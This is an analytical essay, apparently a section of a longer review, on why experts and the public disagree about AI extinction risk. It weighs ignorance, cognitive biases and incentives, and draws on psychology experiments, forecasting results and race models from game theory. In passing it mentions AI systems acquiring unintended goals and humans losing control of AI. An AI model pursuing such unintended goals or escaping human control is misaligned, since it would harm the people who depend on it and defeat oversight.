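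More facts about today's AI would not settle the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk lie at opposite extremes. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the failure of a bad one. LeCun also points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that this history is no guide to a disaster that would leave nobody alive to find one.

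Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in arguments about jobs, where forecasts alone made up almost half of the root disagreements. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, because guests disagreed about what counts as a real human relationship, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure. The researchers think it is useful for the public to know where opponents disagree. Otherwise, they argue, opinion and policy tend to follow swings of attention instead of new information, a concern consistent with Jones and Baumgartner's work.

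The podcast's guests are mostly experts or people close to the field, so the study is weak evidence about the general public. It also analyses the reasons people gave, which may differ from the reasons they had. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments the models extracted and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements. Even a disagreement about causes can come from ignorance, since someone who has never read the experiments on how AI systems acquire unintended goals may hold mistaken beliefs about how those systems will behave. Lack of information could therefore explain more than the 19% figure. Still, the figure suggests that giving both sides the same list of present facts would not resolve most of their disagreement.

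### How much of the gap information explains

The evidence suggests that information explains much of the difference between people who have never thought about AI risk and people who have, but only a small part of the differences among those who have thought about it at length. Headlines made Hoes and Gilardi's participants more concerned, and a single evening changed the views of most of the Harvard newcomers. But eight weeks of study and argument closed only about a fifth of the gap between the institute's two groups, and the participants attributed much of that change to political news. Most legislators and ministers probably know about as much as the newcomers did, so the hopeful view may be right that they would pay more attention if someone explained the danger. Even then, they might disagree about how large it is.

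There are also things about AI risk that nobody knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. It uses two measures, called Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the weight of evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is the total weight minus the weight of evidence against that outcome.

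Suppose an analyst judges that 10% of the weight of evidence supports catastrophe, 30% supports safety and 60% supports neither. Her Belief in catastrophe is 10% and its Plausibility is 70%. A colleague finds 10% of the weight for catastrophe and 90% against it, so both his figures are 10%. If a minister asked for a single probability, both might answer 10%, although the analyst knows far less than her colleague. Reading could help her if somebody else has the evidence she is missing. For AI systems more capable than any that exist, much of that evidence isn't available to anyone, so people must rely on assumptions such as the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly or the worried forecasters' comparison with extinct mammals.

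## The view that ordinary thinking habits distort the judgement

When evidence about advanced AI is lacking, people still form opinions about it, using the same mental shortcuts they use for everything else. Psychologists call these shortcuts heuristics, and they call the predictable errors they cause biases. If biases explain why people misjudge AI risk, more information will help less than the ignorance view implies, because someone can know all the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion.

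Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), applied this research to dangers that could kill everyone. No one had published experiments on how people think about existential risks in particular, so he used experiments on other subjects, such as floods, drowning birds and late student theses. Zoé Roy-Stang and Jim Davies, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), extended his list to about twenty biases and applied it to AI developers, policymakers and the public. For most biases, they described a mistake that people might make about AI and proposed a study to test whether people do make it.

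The usual argument therefore infers from studies of other topics that a bias also distorts judgement about AI. The bias may not be real, since psychologists who repeated well-known experiments over the past fifteen years often failed to get the original results. Even a real bias may make little difference to what people think about AI. Five biases seem especially relevant to AI: judging a danger by the examples one remembers, assuming that growth will continue in a straight line, feeling much the same about small and large numbers, judging the details of something by whether one likes it overall, and waiting for other people to react.

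### Dangers that nobody remembers

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, the errors closely matched what two newspapers chose to report, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

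Availability can also make people underrate dangers they have not lived through. Yudkowsky cites residents of flood plains who refused flood insurance even when it was heavily subsidised. They seemed to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees can add to the problem by stopping the frequent small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does so much damage that the average yearly loss rises.

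The evidence for availability is mixed in the laboratory and stronger outside it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most people wrongly think more English words start with R than have R as their third letter. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested more letters in 1998, they did not find the pattern that availability predicts. But Justin Gallagher showed in 2014, using records from across the United States, that purchases of flood insurance jump in the year after a flood and then fall back to their old level.

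The heuristic implies that people will underrate the risk of an AI catastrophe because nobody remembers one. Six of the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues argued that the absence of past disasters breeds complacency. Today's small failures, such as chatbots' wrong answers, might also limit how serious a failure people can imagine, just as small floods limit how serious a flood they can imagine.

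Availability can also make people overestimate the danger. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical precedents, and Roy-Stang and Davies expect someone who has just watched a film about killer robots to think AI more dangerous. Neither work cites an experiment that shows either error for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines did raise concern, as availability predicts, but readers also learn from such headlines that some experts are worried, which could reasonably raise their concern.

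Relying on the past is sometimes reasonable. Our species has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is good evidence that they are unlikely to kill everyone in any given year. But we have never lived with machines more capable than people, so our survival so far is much weaker evidence about AI.

### Extending a trend

People also tend to underestimate anything that grows by multiplication, an error known as exponential growth bias. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed it in 1975 by asking participants to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman later found the same bias in how households think about loans and savings, and Joris Lammers and colleagues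 found in March 2020 that Americans perceived the spread of the coronavirus as linear.

A simple example shows how large the error can become. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Imagine that the horizon grows from 1 hour to 2 hours in four months. Someone who expects it to keep growing by an hour every four months would predict 5 hours a year later. If it instead keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 16 hours. After two years, the straight-line prediction is 8 hours, while doubling gives 128.

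But two measurements cannot show which forecast is right. Growth might also follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. An S-curve that passes through the same two points and has a ceiling of 6 hours reaches about 5.3 hours a year later, so the straight-line forecast would be nearly correct.

Researchers disagree about which curve fits the real data, and accusing either side of bias does not help to settle this. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's measurements and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point, after which it slows. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth are, and did not offer a forecast of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* called repeated underestimates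 of AI "exponential blindness" and replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that continued the trend on the day the paper appeared. METR's measurements kept rising that spring, which is evidence against a slowdown that had already begun, though not against a later one.

Writers on AI often assert exponential growth bias without testing for it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of humanity failing to understand exponential growth. Its projection that AI will be 200 times more capable than GPT-5 by 2030 treats a doubling of task length as a doubling of capability, though the paper adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) names the bias as one reason why warnings about extinction fail to mobilise people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in its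 tests with 1,063 respondents, but this could have many causes other than the bias.

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner tested whether exponential growth bias affects judgements about AI, in two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, participants underestimated what AI would be able to do. They also rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Whether the low estimates are wrong depends on how fast AI really improves, but participants who reject the implications of their own predictions are inconsistent whatever the true rate. Nathan Meikle attributes this rejection to wishful thinking, since most people do not want AI to be smarter than humans, and if he is right, better arithmetic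 would not correct it.

The university's announcement also shows how bad people are at estimating repeated doubling by intuition. It offers readers a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, and gives the penny's final value as more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Large numbers and strong feelings

People's sense of how serious a danger is depends only weakly on how many it would harm, which psychologists call scope neglect. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to pay for nets that would stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, the group told that 2,000 birds were dying each year offered $80, the group told 20,000 offered $78, and the group told 200,000 offered $88. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single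 exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and answer according to how they feel about that image.

People don't ignore numbers altogether. In a study of chlorinated drinking water that Yudkowsky cites, Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell raised the stated risk of death about 600-fold, and people offered about four times as much money to remove it. Carson reviewed such surveys in 1997, and most of those that tested whether the size of the problem affected people's answers found that it did. The finding that concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims has held up.

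If scope neglect affects opinions about AI, a person could estimate the probability of extinction correctly and still care little more about it than about an accident that killed a thousand people. Yudkowsky also thought he had noticed that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris discussed the end of humanity with perfect calm, as if it belonged to novels and myths, though he called this only an anecdotal observation.

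Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied attitudes to extinction in 2019, though not extinction caused by AI. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most participants saw a larger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. People could give this answer without neglecting scope, because the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of the people alive and extinction kills only the remaining 20% as well. Extinction is by far the greater loss only if one also counts the generations who would never live, and whether to count them is a question of values. More participants judged extinction to be uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

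Feelings may also distort estimates of likelihood. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave participants information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Participants who read that its benefits were high then rated its risks lower, although they had read nothing about risks, and those who read that its risks were high rated its benefits lower. They apparently judged both from a general good or bad feeling about the technology, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Time pressure made the effect stronger. Emir Efendić and colleagues later repeated the experiment with larger samples and confirmed the main result, except that telling participants a technology's benefits were small did not make it seem riskier.

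Such a habit would be particularly misleading about AI, because the benefits and dangers of a powerful technology often grow together. A system good enough to design new medicines may also be good enough to design new poisons. Yudkowsky offered himself as an example. When he first compared future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. After studying the subject in detail, he still expected the greatest benefits from AI but had also come to think it more dangerous than the others.

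The experts in Field's survey also fit the pattern, since those who wanted more powerful AI sooner tended to think that others overstated the catastrophic risks. But this doesn't prove bias, because an expert with good reasons to think AI safe also has good reasons to want it sooner. A better test would repeat Finucane's experiment with AI, for instance by telling people about a medical breakthrough and then asking whether they think humans are likely to lose control of AI.

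### The smoke-filled room

In the late 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where participants were sitting. When participants were alone, 75% reported it. When three participants sat together, at least one person reported it in only 38% of groups. When one participant sat with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it, even as the room grew hazy.

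The shortfall in the groups of three is larger than it looks. If each member had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, about 98% of the groups should have reported it, since the chance of all three failing to do so would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. One explanation is that people in a group each expect somebody else to act. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. Each participant tried to appear calm while looking at the others to see whether the smoke was dangerous, so everyone saw calm faces. Selfishness cannot explain the failure to report the smoke, since it threatened the participants themselves.

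Later research confirmed the effect but limited it. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined decades of experiments and found that bystanders do make people less likely to help, but less so when the emergency is clearly dangerous. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten, and the more bystanders there were, the more likely the victim was to get help. A fight is easy to recognise as an emergency. Bystanders seem to hold each other back mainly when they are unsure whether there is an emergency, and most people are unsure whether AI poses one.

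In 2008 Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to explain inaction on existential risks, and in 2017 he made it the centre of an essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly everything people can. Yudkowsky argued that smoke under a door is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and that an alarm's main function is to let everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that no event would do this for AGI, that experts would keep disagreeing about how far away it was until very late, and that people waiting for an agreed signal would wait too long. He pointed out that even inventors can misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved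 it.

The smoke experiment shows that other people's calm is weak evidence of safety when they may be calm only because everyone else is. It has no bearing on whether a clear signal about AGI will come. The story about Wright doesn't settle that question either, because nobody collects the cases in which an inventor predicted that success was fifty years away and was right. The participants in the experiment were also strangers who sat in silence for a few minutes, whereas people have argued about AI in public for years, and a statement signed by many leading researchers can partly serve as an alarm. The experiment more closely resembles the situation inside a ministry or company where raising the subject might harm someone's reputation.

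### What people think others believe

Researchers can measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they think and what they believe others think. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller did this at Princeton University in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs three of their studies, with 468 students in total. Students said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Those who wrongly thought their opinion was unusual were less willing to act on it and felt more alienated.

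A whole country can share the same misperception. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. Support for major climate policies ranged from 66% to 80%, but respondents guessed on average that it was only 37–43%. People who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why respondents mistook a large majority for a minority.

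Something similar could be true of AI, but the surveys of experts and of the Harvard audience recorded only respondents' own beliefs. Roy-Stang and Davies propose to fill this gap with a survey asking people who see more than a 5% chance of a catastrophe this century whether they are acting and whether they think others are. If the bystander effect applies, those who think nobody else is acting should be the least active. This result would not be conclusive, because people often assume that others are like them, and an inactive person may think others are inactive for that reason alone.

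One forecasting survey gives weak evidence against pluralistic ignorance, which predicts that people worried about AI will underestimate how much attention others pay to the subject. Most of the 421 participants in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were worried about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The median participant predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. However, the question counted only people who put technology ahead of every other problem, and many more may worry about AI without doing so.

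### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

If people have exponential growth bias, they should underestimate how fast AI improves, and researchers can test this by scoring forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes two early contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021 he asked professional forecasters to predict scores on two difficult benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and progress was much faster than they expected. They underestimated it again in the follow-up for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

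The most detailed scores come from the 2022 tournament described earlier. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the average probability across the four outcomes at 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

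One such surprise would prove little, since events with a probability of 10% should happen one time in ten. The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. Even without independence, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'.

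The same forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. A general habit of underestimating change would not produce both errors. The forecasters may have known too little in 2022 about how well language models would improve with size, in which case their error about AI came from ignorance rather than bias.

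More recent forecasts of AI have also tended to be too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but these included three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI had already solved.

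Not everyone underestimates AI. In Epoch AI's survey, half of the participants, who made their forecasts around the start of 2025, expected machines that could do every job by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
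| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the benchmarks, but overestimated progress on one and underestimated it on the other two. They had volunteered because they followed AI closely, so they do not represent experts in general. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from a wider range of people over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, as was the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been slower than the scenario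 predicted.

### Why underestimating capability is not underestimating danger

A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities has not necessarily underestimated its dangers. Faster progress than expected mainly raises the chance that advanced AI will arrive, not the chance that it will then cause a catastrophe, and many sceptics already thought its arrival likely.

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. If they became certain of this and changed nothing else, their final median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

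Faster progress could still make a catastrophe more likely once such AI arrives. If it arrives decades earlier than a sceptic expected, researchers have less time to learn how to control it and governments have less time to adapt, so a sceptic who was counting on that time should become more worried. Forecasts of specific dangerous abilities are also more relevant to risk than benchmarks are. Epoch AI's participants gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. The higher rating means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create such a threat. It doesn't measure how often people would use that help or whether others could stop them.

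### Whether biases can explain any opinion

Psychologists have named more than 200 biases, so a critic can find one to fit any opinion. The critic could say that someone who is calm about AI is avoiding bad news, or that someone who is worried is following worried friends. Roy-Stang and Davies themselves argue that several biases can lead people to either underestimate or overestimate the risk. They also complain that the research lacks order, since psychologists have given some biases several names and do not know how the biases are related.

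The conjunction fallacy is an example of the problem. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Seven independent events with a probability of 90% each will all happen only 48% of the time, while at least one of seven independent events with a probability of 10% each will happen 52% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate the danger because humanity could die out in many ways and one would be enough. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that too many things would have to go wrong, which would mean that worried people overestimate it. Both sides can appeal to the same experiments, but who is right depends on whether an AI catastrophe needs one failure or many, which psychology can't settle.

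Yudkowsky anticipated the objection, warning that every true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will seem to match some psychological error. Knowing about biases can even make people reason worse. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that students who knew more about politics were more biased about gun control and affirmative action, because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked.

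A claim of bias is worth making only if evidence could count against it. Exponential growth bias can be tested in this way, and in one case the evidence did count against it. Participants in Epoch AI's survey underestimated the AI companies' revenue, but many seem to have assumed that it would double or triple within the year, so they had correctly multiplied rather than added. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. Their forecasts were too low because revenue grew almost fivefold, which they could not have predicted by extrapolating the earlier trend.

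## The view that incentives bend beliefs and decisions

A person can know the facts about AI, reason well about them and still have something to gain from the wrong answer. Critics often say AI companies' fast-growing revenue explains why they keep building systems their own leaders have called dangerous.

Incentives can distort beliefs and decisions about AI risk in five ways, only some of which involve an error about the risk. People may say what benefits them while believing something else, or they may come to believe it. The AI industry may attract people who already think the risk is small. Competitors may judge the risk correctly and race anyway, because each expects the others to. Within organisations, warnings may not get from the engineer who notices a problem to the manager who decides what to do about it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

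### Saying what pays

An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may tell investors that his products are safe. People who trust him will then misjudge the risk, even though he has not. Outsiders usually need internal documents to prove that public statements differ from private beliefs. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues used such documents to show this difference at the oil company ExxonMobil. They found that 63–83% of the global warming projections its scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, although the company had publicly cast doubt on climate models for years.

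People can also have a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise in writing never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Such agreements distort outsiders' picture of what the people closest to the systems think.

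Some AI leaders, however, have sounded more alarmed than their conduct suggests. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers the unflattering explanation that around 2015, talented executives could attract attention and tens of millions of dollars by saying such things to funders who perhaps believed them more sincerely. The essay distinguishes what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen to them. An executive might be honest about the first two and still not expect to die, which resembles Carlsmith's point about distance.

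The essay presents this as a guess, and outsiders can't check it. Its writers want to stop the development of superintelligence, so they have a stake in how the public sees these executives.

### Believing what pays

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has reasons to want. The person doing it is not lying and usually doesn't notice. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied it in the 1990s with a mock lawsuit about a road accident. One student played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and another played the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case. They knew that a judge had read the same material and made an award, and each privately guessed the amount. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they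 failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version in which some students learned which side they were on before they read the file and others only afterwards. When students knew their side from the start, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it later. Reading the file as a plaintiff apparently changed what a student took from it, and an estimate formed before a student knew their side was harder to bias afterwards.

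The design rules out two other explanations. The students earned a bonus if their guess was close to the judge's award, so they had no reason to state a figure they didn't believe. Because the experimenters assigned the sides at random, a student who sympathised with motorcyclists could not choose to represent one. Spamann (2024) notes that studies of practising lawyers lack this safeguard, since lawyers have some choice about whom they work for. He also reports that other researchers replicated the experiments in 2019.

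Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce the bias. They had 98 business students negotiate in pairs, with the results counting towards their grades. Before negotiating, students in 23 of the 49 pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
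|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In an earlier experiment, merely telling people about the bias had no effect on it. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

But the 4% is a single pair, and the instructions hinted at which way students should revise their guesses. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, repeated the exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools. The exercise reduced the bias in the students' predictions, but not in their opinions about what a fair settlement would be. The paper also cites a study of practising lawyers in real cases, in which the exercise didn't help. That study's researchers suggested that people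 with more invested in the outcome resist correction more strongly.

Self-serving judgements also appear where real money is at stake. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. Each side tended to compare local salaries with those in districts that suited its case, and strikes were more common where the two sides' comparisons differed more. But the negotiators may have chosen convenient districts for tactical reasons, so the study can't show whether they believed their comparisons were fair.

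Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI developers. But if half an hour in a pretend role can shift a student's forecast by thousands of dollars, years of employment and a large shareholding could plausibly shift a developer's view of her company's safety tests. Her evidence is at least as ambiguous as the students' file, and she has no judge to announce the right answer and perhaps correct her. Even lawyers, who do hear from judges, may not learn much. Babcock and colleagues expected that it would take many disappointing verdicts before a litigant blamed his own judgement rather than unfair judges. A campaigner or safety researcher whose career depends on the danger being real also has a stake, and nothing in the experiments suggests that she is less susceptible.

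### Who chooses to build

An industry can be too optimistic even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose a thousand engineers each consider founding an AI company, and their honest estimates of the risk vary around the truth. If only the fifty with the lowest estimates go ahead, nearly all the founders will underestimate the risk, even though the thousand were right on average.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* similarly argues that none of OpenAI's founders were among the people who already worried in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket. But founders do not always think the risk is small. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The business may instead select people who think that the danger is real and that they would handle it better than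 anyone else, which could be true of at most one company.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, decided that a few could do little harm and imported some for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In such cases the most optimistic person decides for everyone else, and the more people who could act, the more mistaken the most optimistic one is likely to be. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

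Suppose *N* developers each have a chance *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that none of them is wrong is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one releases the system is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five developers and a 20% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The dangerous system will probably be released even if every developer cares only about the common good.

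A developer who understands this can correct for it without consulting anyone. She should ask how far to trust her estimate if she turns out to be the only one who thinks the system is safe. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case where a project's value is as likely to be negative as positive and the typical error in estimating it is one unit. If only one person could act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

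The 67% depends on the developers' mistakes being independent. AI companies read the same papers, hire each other's staff and run similar tests, so they probably share many of their errors. If they shared all of them, the chance that at least one was wrong would fall to 20%. But the chance that all five were wrong together, leaving no cautious competitor to object, would rise from about 1 in 3,000 to 20%.

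*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually does good. It cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their own advice to hold back when others disagree. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. This is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker where a mistake could be irreversible, because past mavericks acted in a world that could recover when they were wrong.

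The same arithmetic works against cautious measures. If a treaty to slow AI development needed five signatures, and each government had an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty would fail 67% of the time.

### Racing with correct beliefs

A developer may see the danger clearly and keep building because she expects her competitors to. People who describe AI development as an arms race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each player does better by building, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that this game may be the wrong model of AI development.

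In her simplest version, two sides have ten units of wealth each, and building weapons costs one. If only one side builds, it takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that the weapons destroy both sides. The table gives one side's average payoff for three probabilities of destruction.

| | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
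| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

When there is no chance of destruction, building is better whatever the rival does, since 9 beats 0 and −1 beats −10. Both sides therefore build, and each ends up one unit worse off than if neither had. When destruction is certain, building is always worse, even if the rival intends to build. When the chance of destruction is 50%, the best choice is to do what the rival does. A player who expects the rival to hold back should hold back, because 0 beats −1, and one who expects the rival to build should build, because −6 beats −10. Two players who trust each other can then both hold back, and neither gains by cheating.

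Let *d* be the chance of destruction if anyone builds. If the rival doesn't build, building yields 9 − 20*d* on average, which beats the 0 from not building only if *d* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building too yields −1 − 10*d*, which beats the −10 from not building only if *d* is below 90%. So a player should build whatever the rival does when *d* is under 45%, copy the rival when it is between 45% and 90%, and never build when it is above 90%.

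On these numbers, the AI executives who have mentioned risks of 10–25% would be in an ordinary arms race. But the numbers are made up, as Grace says, and under them extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only when *d* is below about 8%. A developer who puts the risk at 25% should then build if her rivals build and hold back if they hold back.

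She builds when they do because, in this game, the danger is the same with one builder as with two, so her restraint saves nobody. Real competitors may add to the danger, for example by making each other hurry. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units and one builder creates a 25% risk, a second builder would need to raise the risk only to about 32% to make restraint the better choice, even against a rival who is certain to build.

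Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one case the opponent puts all its effort into speed, and AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player who works only on safety has no chance of winning, but the opponent benefits from half of that work. This is still the best choice in the model, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace considers her models flawed and claims only that it is far from obvious whether going faster helps.

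She points out that, outside the models, societies often slow down valuable technologies. US regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide, and many countries restrict human cloning without a treaty. People also don't need an agreement to avoid an action that is plainly bad for whoever takes it. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, because people know it is bad for them.

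The comparison with sand works only if nearly everyone agrees that building is bad for the builder. A developer who puts the risk at 2% sees an arms race, while a more worried rival sees a chance to hold back together, and the unilateralist's curse makes it likely that somebody will think the risk is low. People also differ in what they stand to gain. A founder may hope for enormous fame and power if the AI is safe, while an engineer may reason that leaving would hardly change the risk but would cost her a very large salary. Both may estimate the danger correctly and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else.

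Elon Musk said in June 2025 that worry about making *The Terminator* real had slowed him down, until he realised that it was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a pause when it has no significant lead over competitors follows similar logic. Someone who reasons this way assumes that her own choice won't change what rivals do. If she is wrong, she has misjudged her competitors rather than AI.

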